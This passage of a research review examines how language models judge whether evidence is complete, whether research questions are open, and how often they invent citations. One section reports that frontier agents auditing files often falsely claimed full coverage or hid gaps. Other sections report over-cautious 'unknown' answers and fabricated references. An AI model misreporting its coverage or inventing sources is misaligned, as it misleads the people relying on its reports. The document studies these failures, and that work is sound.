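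Changes that improved accuracy for one kind of evidence or one model often reduced it for another. Under the rule, reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy on explicitly partial evidence by 35 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on evidence with the wrong scope by 11 points. On partial evidence with a distraction, adding reasoning to the certificate lowered accuracy by 30 points for Qwen and 37 for Haiku but raised it by 20 for Gemma.

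The certificates also give some idea of where the judgement fails. When a certificate led to a wrong answer, a program looked for the first wrong field. This was the description of what the evidence covered in 50% of Qwen's errors, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's, and the description of the question's scope in about a quarter of each model's errors. In the rest (26% for Qwen, 31% for Haiku and 1% for Gemma), both descriptions were adequate but the model still drew the wrong conclusion. The fields record what a model wrote, which may differ from what determined its answer, but they suggest that Gemma can apply the rule once it has described the evidence correctly.

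### Real proceedings and drug labels

A second part of CROWN-QA uses real documents, in 533 sets of three. In 266 of the sets, the question is whether a phrase appears in the title of any paper in two collections from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. The model sees the full title lists of both collections, the full list of one, or a selection of titles from both. These are the results with the rule and step-by-step reasoning:

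| Titles shown | Right answer | Qwen: right | Haiku: right | Gemma: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both full lists | No | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| One full list | Unknown | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| A selection from both | Unknown | 67% | 28% | 3% |

As with the invented cases, the models detected when a whole collection was missing but often treated a selection as the full list. With all five prompts, partial evidence was at least as hard for the models to judge as evidence with the wrong scope.

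Excessive caution was sometimes a larger problem than over-closure. When the prompt stated the rule without asking for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about proceedings, even when it had both full lists. Yet it seemed rash on the invented pairs, so testing it on only one of the two sets would give a misleading picture.

The other 267 sets use drug labels from DailyMed, a US government website. In one, the question is whether the Warnings and Precautions section of a label for the drug atropine contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The full section supports a "no". The subsection on raised blood pressure doesn't, because it is complete but is only part of that section. Nor do the label's opening Highlights, which carry a notice that they don't contain everything a prescriber needs. With the rule and reasoning, the models were right in 85 to 100% of cases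 for each kind of extract. These extracts contain more clues about whether they are complete, because section numbers mark where the text starts and stops and the Highlights are explicitly labelled as incomplete.

Even a correct "no" about the atropine label means only that a phrase is missing from a section. The label could still warn about kidney disease in different words.

### When the prompt says what is complete

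*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) removed the need to interpret ordinary wording. Its prompts state the rule for missing facts and name the kinds of fact for which the record is complete. In one example, software may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed its tests but doesn't mention approval. Under the open-world rule, the answer to "may it go live?" is "unknown", and under the closed-world rule it is "no". Under the local rule, the answer depends on whether the prompt declares the record complete for permissions to go live.

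Here models made the opposite mistake, often answering "unknown" when the record supported a "no". Under the local rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered "no" in 62% of cases where the prompt declared the record complete for the fact in question, and Mistral Medium 3.5 did so in 57%. In the rest they mostly answered "unknown". Neither ever answered "no" where the record was open. In a version that asked for a decision, both models requested more information in more than 20% of the cases where they should have refused permission.

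Overall accuracy hides this failure because many questions have the same answer under every rule. A model that always read missing facts by one fixed rule would score 70% overall but fail every set of questions whose answer depends on the rule. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, scored 99.9% overall, so the questions aren't confusing in themselves.

Even models from the same family can err in opposite directions. In another version of the test, some facts came from a source that was complete for them and others from a partial source. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from the partial source as a "no" in 30% of cases, but failed to accept the complete source in only 5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro never made the first mistake and made the second in 14%. It therefore seems wrong to say that language models in general are too quick to treat absence as a "no". The CROWN-QA and ClosureBench results may differ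 because a formal list of complete facts makes everything else look doubtful, while a plain list of titles looks finished. Nobody has tested this by giving the same models both kinds of prompt.

### Frontier models reporting their own coverage

The CROWN-QA paper tests only small models, so its scores can't show how frontier models would do on the master index and the highlights digest. The best evidence on frontier models comes from a different task, in which an agent reviews a set of files and then reports what it covered.

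In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five such jobs, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Each job's files fit within every model's input limit, and the researchers prompted the agent to describe how it had scoped its review. They then checked each run's log to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

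In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed full coverage. In another 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in only 20% did it admit the gap. Claude Opus 5 did not admit the gap in 59% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 75% for Claude Fable 5 and 95% for GPT-5.6-Sol. More capable models within a family were no more likely to admit gaps. Telling agents to share the work among helper agents increased coverage, but when a review was still incomplete, the agents were no more likely to admit it.

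The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 2% of the time when they hadn't. In runs where the agent falsely claimed full coverage, it missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% in runs where it opened every file. If a report with that false claim mentions no problem with the billing code, a reader may take that as a "no" when the answer is unknown.

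These rates probably overstate the problem for easier jobs. Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. In CROWN-QA, a model has to work out what someone else's source covers from a short description, whereas these agents had a record of their own reading. Frontier models may therefore judge a stated scope well and still misreport how far they searched.

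### Noticing what is missing

A model can find out that a source is incomplete by noticing a gap in it. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest form of this in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models an original document (a poem, a sequence of numbers or a proposed change to computer code) and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing, a task that a simple program could do perfectly.

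The best of 14 models at finding deleted text, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 69.6%. Three models were much better at finding inserted lines, scoring about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deletions because attention, the mechanism by which they draw on earlier parts of a text, has nothing to attend to where a line is gone. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also shows where the deletions are.

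A later model did much better on poems and slightly better on numbers and code. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about describing tests in a standard format, reran AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4. With the original prompts, the model scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers and 44.7% on code, compared with 72.7%, 96.0% and 40.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. Its code score was low because it listed about 13 lines per document when only about 4 were missing, though it found 99.9% of the missing lines. A first attempt at the rerun scored far lower, before the researchers split the work into batches and checked the output. The claim in the 2025 AbsenceBench paper's full title, that language models can't tell what's missing, doesn't hold for this model on poems or numbers.

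Judging a literature search is harder than this, because there is no original to compare it with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies a closer case, where models check clinical notes for omitted information without having a complete note to refer to. Looking harder didn't solve the problem, but listing the items that should be present and checking for each one helped.

### Empty cells in a table of research

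One can apply the same idea to a whole literature by making a table with problems as rows and methods as columns. A program can then flag the empty cells as possible research gaps. Han (2026), in *Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval*, built a system that does this for papers on AI agents. Its table had 7 problems and 10 methods, and 60 of the 70 cells were empty. Han sampled 20 of the empty cells and judged 12 to be plausible research gaps. Of the other eight, four had only indirect support in the papers, three were too broad to act on, and one combined a problem and a method that made no sense together.

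With a sample of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the share of plausible gaps runs from about 39% to 78%. Han was also the only judge. The label "plausible" means that a study of that problem with that method would make sense, not that Han searched the wider literature and found none.

The table also fails the scope condition. It was based on only 12 papers, which the system had selected for three queries from a collection of 100. If each paper belongs in one cell, 12 papers can fill at most 12 cells, so at least 58 would be empty even if researchers had tried every combination. A paper that fills one of the "gaps" could be among the other 88. Han therefore warns against reading an empty cell as a definite claim about the broader literature. Someone choosing a research project can use the table as a list of places to search next.

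## Do models say plainly when a research question is open?

Someone with a list of possible gaps like Han's will probably next ask a language model whether anyone has already studied them. The medical tests didn't cover this question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked it of six current systems (OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). When the systems had to answer yes or no, they usually recognized that an unstudied question was unstudied, but their ordinary answers to the same question often gave a different impression.

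One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6-Sol's ordinary answer was "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", and it cited an earlier paper on simulating privacy decisions. In a separate session with the same evidence, Sol answered "no" and put the chance of an earlier study at 30%. The earlier paper had tested other privacy settings and used much more history about each user, and Sol agreed with this description after reading the full text.

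### The reporting gap

For what Zyskind calls the normal answer, the model receives a request like one a researcher might type before starting a project. The researcher wants to check the literature and asks whether anyone has studied the question. For the forced answer, the model must reply "yes" or "no" in a new session, give a probability that someone has studied the question, and name the study if the answer is "yes". A "yes" means only that a study exists, so both settled and inconclusive questions can get one.

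Two AI models, one from each company, then sort the normal answers into three classes without knowing which system wrote them or whether the question is really open. An answer counts as "studied" if it says that someone has studied the question. It counts as "open" if it says that nobody has and describes earlier work in a way that fits. Everything else is "hedged", including answers that call a question open but describe earlier papers as having done most of the work. For questions that are in fact open,

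reporting gap = 100 × (share of forced answers that are "no" − share of normal answers that are plainly "open")

If a model judges 90% of open questions to be unstudied and plainly says so for 60%, its gap is 30 points. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model that wrongly judged every question to be studied would have a gap of zero.

### Finding questions that nobody has studied

A test like this needs questions known to be open, which are hard to find. Zyskind took 40 from the abstracts of the highest-rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The papers first became public in July 2026 or later, after the models were trained. Zyskind limited the models' searches to papers available before the submission deadline and excluded the paper that answered each question. Reviewers accepted the papers as new, which is good evidence that the questions were open, although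 reviewers can overlook earlier work.

Zyskind also built "ladders" from questions that published papers had answered. Each ladder changes one core part of the question (the task or setting, the method, the outcome or the study design), then two parts, then moves the question to a distant field. Suppose a paper tested whether training a model on its own corrected mistakes makes its computer code more accurate. Changing one part could give a question about the code's speed. Zyskind kept an altered question only if searches found no paper that answered it, so "open" here means "not identified by our search".

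In another 36 pairs, Zyskind replaced a real name in a studied question with an invented one that returned no hits in scholarly or web searches, much as Mo and colleagues did with "blirbex". The label "unstudied" is safest for these invented-name questions, since nobody can have studied something that doesn't exist. The ladders and pairs contain 503 questions. All six systems answered 100 of them in both formats.

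Some labels are probably still wrong. These errors would affect the accuracy scores more than the reporting gap, because the gap compares two answers from the same model.

### How often the systems said so

These are the results for the 40 conference questions. In the last column, every system read the same list of papers, which Astra had found, instead of running its own search.

| System | Judged unstudied | Plainly called open | Reporting gap | Gap with the same papers |
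|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 | 65 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 | 45 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 | 42 |

Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions to be unstudied but plainly said so for three. The systems rarely claimed outright that someone had studied a question. They mostly acknowledged that it was open while saying that related work had answered most of it. Opus had the same gap as Luna in its own searches, but its answers were less useful because it judged fewer questions correctly and called fewer of them open.

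The gaps were just as large on the open questions from the ladders and invented names, at 41 to 87 points. Low confidence doesn't explain them, because in 127 of the 210 cases where the forced answer put the chance of an earlier study at 10% or less, the normal answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. A general habit of vague writing doesn't explain them either. When someone had studied a ladder question and the answering paper was available, the systems plainly said so in 88 to 100% of normal answers.

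Hedged answers have some merit, though, since the forced format doesn't allow "partly". If a published study differs from the proposed one in only one respect, telling the researcher that most of the work exists may be both true and helpful, but Zyskind's scheme counts that answer as hedged. Whether a hedge misleads depends on how accurately the answer describes the earlier papers.

### Papers that were not as close as the answer claimed

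To check this, Zyskind graded every cited paper from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (answers the question). Grade 3 means the paper differs from the question in one core part, and grade 2 means it differs in several. The AI coders recorded how close the paper came to answering the question according to the model's answer. GPT-6-Astra, which did not see that answer, graded how close the paper actually came.

On the conference questions, the systems claimed 43 times that a paper answered the question or missed it by only one part, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the systems later checked the same papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of their 34 wrong claims. Astra was both a grader and one of the systems tested, but the finding doesn't depend on Astra checking itself, because the other five systems rejected 25 of their own 28 wrong claims.

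In the ladders, Astra, Luna and Sonnet were mostly right to hedge by calling a paper a near match when Zyskind had changed one part of its question. They were mostly wrong when two parts had changed or the question had moved to a distant field. Of the 138 wrong claims in these harder cases, 109 were about the paper from which Zyskind had built the question. Checking the papers separately removed 120 of the 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of the 245 correct claims about one-part changes, so the models were not simply rejecting everything.

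Some of the hedging on the ladders was therefore accurate. Hedging was also most common on questions with one changed part, where 81% of normal answers implied some earlier study, compared with 46% after two changes. The conference questions are more worrying because about four in five of the near-match claims there were false.

### What sets off the hedging

Zyskind asked the same open ladder questions twice, each time with four papers. One list included the paper each question came from, and the other replaced it with a paper that shared only the topic. When the source paper was replaced, hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, but the share of forced judgements that were "no" changed little, from 97% to 91%.

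Nearly all of that fall came from OpenAI's systems, whose hedging dropped by about 50 points each. Hedging dropped by 12 points for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and rose by 2 for Opus. Memory may explain part of the difference, since Anthropic's systems could name most of the removed papers without a list. Across all six systems, the replacement cut hedging by 47 points when the model didn't remember the paper and by 14 when it did. Among normal answers written with only the topical papers, 81% of those that named the missing paper hedged, compared with 17% of the others.

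The effect was smaller on the conference questions. After the closest paper was removed from the list, 43% of answers were hedged, compared with 55% after a less related one was removed. Answers also seem to depend on how sensible the question sounds. Zyskind filled a fixed template with real terms, and the answers implied earlier study for 1% of nonsensical combinations, 7% of far-fetched ones and 19% of plausible ones. The forced answers classified 98 to 100% of these combinations as unstudied.

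More capable models tended to have larger reporting gaps. Zyskind gave 22 models, some of them from 2024 and 2025, the same 120 questions and papers, and ranked the models by a public index of capability. The rank correlation between capability and the reporting gap was +0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.94 (+1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model can have a large gap only if it judges most open questions correctly, and some older models judged them so badly that their gaps were negative. But on the conference questions, the share of answers that plainly said "open" also fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.75. Among the 16 current models, the correlation between capability and the gap was weaker, at +0.59, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.89, so the trend may be slight within a single generation.

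### Rebuilding the answer

Since the models judged well and checked papers well, Zyskind combined those two steps into a new answer, using a fixed template instead of having a model write the final text. The answer begins with the forced judgement. It then uses the model's check of the closest paper to explain what that paper leaves unanswered, and lists the other papers as related work.

On the conference questions, 95% of Astra's rebuilt answers said plainly that the question was open, up from 8%. When all six systems read the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Much of this gain comes from the template, which prints the judgement plainly whether or not it is correct. With the shared papers, Fable judged 82% of the questions to be unstudied, and 82% of its rebuilt answers said so.

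A mix of 30 studied and 30 open questions gives a fairer test, since a template that always printed "open" would get half of them wrong. Astra's normal answers plainly stated the true status 47% of the time, and its rebuilt answers did so 88% of the time. For Sonnet, the rates were 68% and 95%.

A simple change of wording did almost as well. When Zyskind asked "Which published studies have addressed the following research question, and what did they find?", the share of answers that plainly stated the question's true status rose to 85% for Astra and 90% for Sonnet. Telling the models to state their judgement first helped much less, because the rest of the answer still made the question sound partly answered. With the shared papers, this instruction raised the share of open conference questions that the models plainly reported as open from 52% to 63%.

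Checking papers superficially can also make answers worse. When Astra worked from abstracts alone, it dropped the paper that answered the question from 27% of its answers to the studied questions. When it had the full texts, it dropped none of these papers.

We don't yet know whether any of this changes what researchers do. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise on the project. When an answer didn't plainly say "open", they told the researcher to explain what the project adds to earlier work in 84% of cases, compared with 23% when it did. But they recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers, so they didn't take the hedges to mean that the work was already done. Rebuilding the answers cut how often one pair of AI readers advised explaining the contribution from 70% to 39%, but another pair's rate fell only from 52% to 49%. A doctoral student new to the field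 might react more strongly to "substantially studied" than a language model does, or might ignore it.

### "Is it novel?" is a different question

Asking "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. A question can be unstudied and still add little to what people know, so a model asked whether it is "novel" may judge its merit as well as report on the literature. Other tests from 2026 show that this judgement is unsteady.

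In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected submissions to a machine learning conference whose reviewers had agreed on whether the work was original. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all older than Zyskind's six, judged which of two ideas was more novel. Some pairs matched an original human idea with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one prompt for these pairs included a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Removing that sentence changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and cut its accuracy by 52.6 points. As with the reporting gap, doubtful labels can't explain this, since two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

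Giving the judges related papers helped some and made others worse. Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases in which a judge changed a correct verdict to a wrong one because of the papers. In one, a model had called an idea novel because it combined two concepts. After reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients, although neither paper had combined them. This resembles the hedging that Zyskind saw when a close paper was on the list. One judge made the opposite error. It had recognised an idea as a mix of known parts, then called it novel because the papers it received didn't contain that mix. Ten hand-picked cases can't show which error is more common. The prompt also told the judges not to credit trivial innovation, so rejecting an unstudied combination was sometimes correct.

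Models can also make research sound newer than it is. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), AI judges rated research questions written by models as highly novel and strongly preferred them to questions from real papers, while experts in the field preferred the real ones. The bias in Zyskind's title is therefore specific to cases where a model compares someone's question with a list of related papers. Numerical grades don't easily solve this problem, because models avoid the ends of the scale, as *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found.

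Zyskind cites Nov-Gauge, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, for the finding that models gave unsupported explanations even when they correctly judged the overlap between papers.

### When the model doesn't know the answering paper

The rebuilt answer relies on the forced judgement, whose accuracy depends on the papers the model has seen or remembers. Zyskind tested this with 40 studied ladder questions. The models received either a list that included the paper answering the question or a list of papers on the same topic that left it out. Zyskind also checked separately whether the models could name that paper from memory.

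| Answering paper | Astra judged it studied | Sonnet judged it studied |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 100% of 40 | 98% of 40 |
| Not on the list, but the model could name it | 92% of 26 | 68% of 28 |
| Neither on the list nor remembered | 21% of 14 | 25% of 12 |

In the last row, Astra recognised 3 of 14 studied questions (21%) and labelled the other 11 unstudied. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 51%. A low rate is still plausible, because Sonnet's result is similar and a model is unlikely to reliably detect a study it has never seen.

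The arithmetic used for silence in the literature also shows how much such a "no" should change a researcher's estimate. With only topical papers on the list, Astra answered "no" to 95% of open questions. It also answered "no" to 79% of studied questions when the answering paper was neither on the list nor in its memory. If any answering paper would be missing from both, the likelihood ratio is 0.79/0.95, or 0.83, and a "no" lowers a researcher's estimate that the question has been studied from 50% to only 45%. Using all 40 questions, including those whose paper Astra remembered, a "no" lowers the estimate to about 25%. The 98% accuracy on the conference questions doesn't reveal this weakness, because a model that said "no" whenever it saw no answering paper would do just as well there.

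The normal answers gave no better warning. When the answering paper was missing from the list, Astra plainly called 42% of the studied questions open and hedged on only 12%. It hedged on 70% of truly open questions when a closely related paper was on the list. Astra hedged in response to related work on the list, and its hedges were no guide to the risk that it had missed a study.

Almost all of these questions concern machine learning, where new papers usually appear free online and in English. A paper that answers one of them is probably easier to find than a French report on fonio. In a neglected field, a model may find few related papers that give it reason to hedge, and it may be more likely to miss the one that answers the question. Its answers would then include more plain statements that a question is open, and more of those statements would be false. Zyskind's tests can't show whether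 this happens.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

People make this error too. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, scattered over papers and letters, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website, Erdős Problems. "Open" has a slightly different meaning there, that a problem is unsolved, even if many people have worked on it. But someone can still wrongly label a problem open because they never saw a published solution. On the pages of open problems, Bloom warns that the status reflects his current belief and that there may be literature he doesn't know of, and he advises readers to search for themselves before putting serious effort into a solution.

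In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was then working at OpenAI, asked GPT-5 to search for solutions to every problem on the open list. They describe the results in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution despite the "open" label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, but GPT-5 was sometimes "overly enthusiastic" about the partial progress. A year later, Zyskind's systems overrated related papers in much the same way.

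These solutions were easy to miss. A 1984 paper settled problem 515 by proving a more general result in different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős or the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it depends on an earlier article in German. Even the standard review of the paper omitted the comment. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on another problem from the list before finding its solution in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

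Sellke had posted that the ten problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then described these finds as GPT-5 solving ten "previously unsolved" problems, in a post he later deleted. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Bloom as explaining that "open" on the site means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it".

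### How much a failed search is worth

Bloom, Terence Tao and others began after October to note on the site when GPT-5 or another model had searched for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. Solutions found later give a rough idea of how reliable these records are.

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI system on the 700 problems still marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system correctly addressed 13 of them, eight of which already had published solutions. Six of those eight have numbers below 1,000. Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 problems by August 2025, so the October search had probably included these six and missed them. In that case it found at most 10 of 16 existing solutions, or 63%.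 If a search misses 37% of published solutions, finding nothing lowers the chance that a problem has been solved from 10%, for example, to about 4%. The true miss rate was probably higher, since people have found more old solutions since then, though newer models may also search better.

Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step was checking whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the problem Erdős had meant. They once counted nine solutions as new, but further checking cut that to five. They suspect that even some of these were found years ago by mathematicians who thought them too minor to publish. Problem 1089 shows how a solution can be overlooked, because an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers it and its authors seem not to have noticed.

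Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate and co-author of the paper, had the same trouble in separate work. On Christmas morning 2025, he announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333 on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts. AI models have since solved Erdős problems that were truly open, so these early mistakes are weak evidence about what models can prove. But solved problems have continued to be mislabeled as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists solutions that AI produced with little human help and that had no known precedent at the time. Nobody has identified comparable literature for 57 of them, but somebody later did for 24. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems that AI agents helped to audit, dropped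 a question about groups because the answer had already been published.

A model may fail to mention a paper that answers the question, even if it can cite that paper in another session. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. The model first argued for a wrong answer, partly by claiming that one of them had asked about it on a web forum and been told the same. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant proof of a lower bound, which they later matched with a construction. They believed they had a new result until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same bound nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof. When they then asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the right answer and cited Alon's paper.

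## Do models claim a consensus where few or no studies exist?

Hedging makes an open question sound partly answered. Some answers go further: asked about treatment C, which nobody has tested, a model may reply that studies show a benefit or that experts agree on one. This is hallucinated consensus, a claim that researchers agree, or that studies show something, when few or no studies exist. (A hallucination, in this field, is a plausible but false statement from a language model.)

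Such a claim can rest on invented studies, on real studies stretched beyond what they tested, or on no named source at all.

| Form | Example | What a reader has to do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented study | "A 2019 trial found that C prevents heart attacks" | Look for the trial |
| Stretched study | "B prevents heart attacks", based on one inconclusive trial of 75 patients | Find the trial and read it |
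| Agreement without a source | "Experts generally agree that C helps" | Search the whole literature |

Most of the measurements concern invented studies, probably because they are the easiest to check.

### Twenty-four references on binge eating disorder

People with binge eating disorder repeatedly eat large amounts of food and feel unable to stop. Researchers have run about a dozen trials of digital treatments for it, such as apps and online programmes, compared with more than 100 for depression. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in June 2025 to review the evidence on digital treatments for binge eating disorder, using at least 20 peer-reviewed sources.

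GPT-4o supplied 24 references for a review. Linardon searched for each one by author and title in Google Scholar, then in other databases, and then checked the journal issue where it should have appeared. Eleven did not exist. Of the 13 real ones, eight were correct in every detail. Anyone who trusted the list would have thought the review drew on nearly twice as many publications as it did.

Clicking on the links would not have exposed every invented reference. Linardon requested six reviews in total, and their invented references included 33 DOIs, the permanent codes that link to articles. Of these, 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

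The six reviews covered three disorders, with a general overview and a review of digital treatments for each. Body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, is the least studied of the three.

| Disorder | Trials of digital treatments | Invented references, overview | Invented references, digital treatments | Invented, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
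| Major depression | More than 100 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | About 12 | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | Fewer | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

GPT-4o invented far fewer references for depression than for the other two disorders. But the rate didn't consistently rise as the literature got smaller. The review with the fewest trials behind it had about half the rate of the one on binge eating. In that review, GPT-4o stopped at 17 references, although the prompt asked for at least 20. Each cell comes from a single answer, and references within one answer may share a cause. The statistical tests treat all 176 references as separate observations, so they make the differences look more certain than they are.

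The real references were less reliable for body dysmorphic disorder too. Ten of 34 had no errors (29%), compared with 64% for depression and 60% for binge eating disorder. (The paper's abstract gives 59% for body dysmorphic disorder, but its table and text have 10 of 34.)

Linardon checked whether the sources existed but not whether the reviews described the evidence correctly, so we don't know how often GPT-4o overstated what the real trials had found. Results for three mental disorders are also a weak basis for guessing the rate for a rare disease or a crop such as fonio.

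### Ten models and four fields

Naser (2026) ran a much larger test in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Ten models produced 69,557 references in four fields without searching. A program looked for each reference in three databases and scored the match from 0 to 100, mainly on the title. At the strict cutoff of 80, the share of references that failed ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models from 2025.

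These rates overstate how much the models invented. Of the references that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model look up 75 of these on the web, and 71 turned out to be real. Counting all references in that range as real lowers the overall failure rate from 42% to 17%, with individual models ranging from 9% to 24%.

The strict failure rate was lowest for language technology and AI (27%), followed by biomedicine (39%), climate science (42%) and structural engineering (50%). Naser attributes this to AI papers being mostly free online and so appearing more often in training text. However, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of GPT-4o, found more real references in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences, which publish far more papers.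 The study attributes part of this difference to the humanities citing older works, which GPT-4o was much better at recalling. All ten models Naser tested also did worse when asked for recent references than for foundational ones. Models may therefore invent more references on a new topic than on an old, inactive one of the same size.

Naser also put the questions to the models without asking for sources, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Invented studies may therefore be a smaller problem in casual use than these rates suggest, but an answer without references can still include a phrase like "research shows". Naser's program searched for authors, journals and DOIs, so it would have missed such phrases.

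### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to invent answers. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and doesn't penalize wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher on average than an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

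They propose choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

If we set the expected score of a guess above zero and multiply by (1 − t), we get p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t. A guess is therefore expected to gain points only if the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

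| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every column. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a model's search finds nothing, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting it doesn't know when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

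Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. A DOI is about as arbitrary as a birthday. Among the real references GPT-4o gave in Linardon's test, 38% of the DOIs were wrong, compared with 16% of the titles. A paper on a neglected disease is also more likely than one on depression to have been mentioned only once in the training text.

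The proofs by Kalai and colleagues are about errors in general. The link from test scores to invented studies is an argument about incentives, which they didn't test by training one model under each scoring rule and comparing them.

The proposal also doesn't distinguish between "I don't know whether treatment C works" and "nobody has tested C". A model that had never come across treatment A's trials could just as honestly say it didn't know whether A works, whereas "nobody has tested C" is a claim about the world that can be right or wrong. A test that included unstudied questions, with "nobody has tested it" as the correct answer, would reward that reply even under ordinary scoring, but such questions are easy to leave out. MedEvidence, for example, excluded empty reviews. A penalty for wrong answers could make models more willing to admit ignorance without making them any better at recognising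 that a question is unstudied.

### The pull of famous papers

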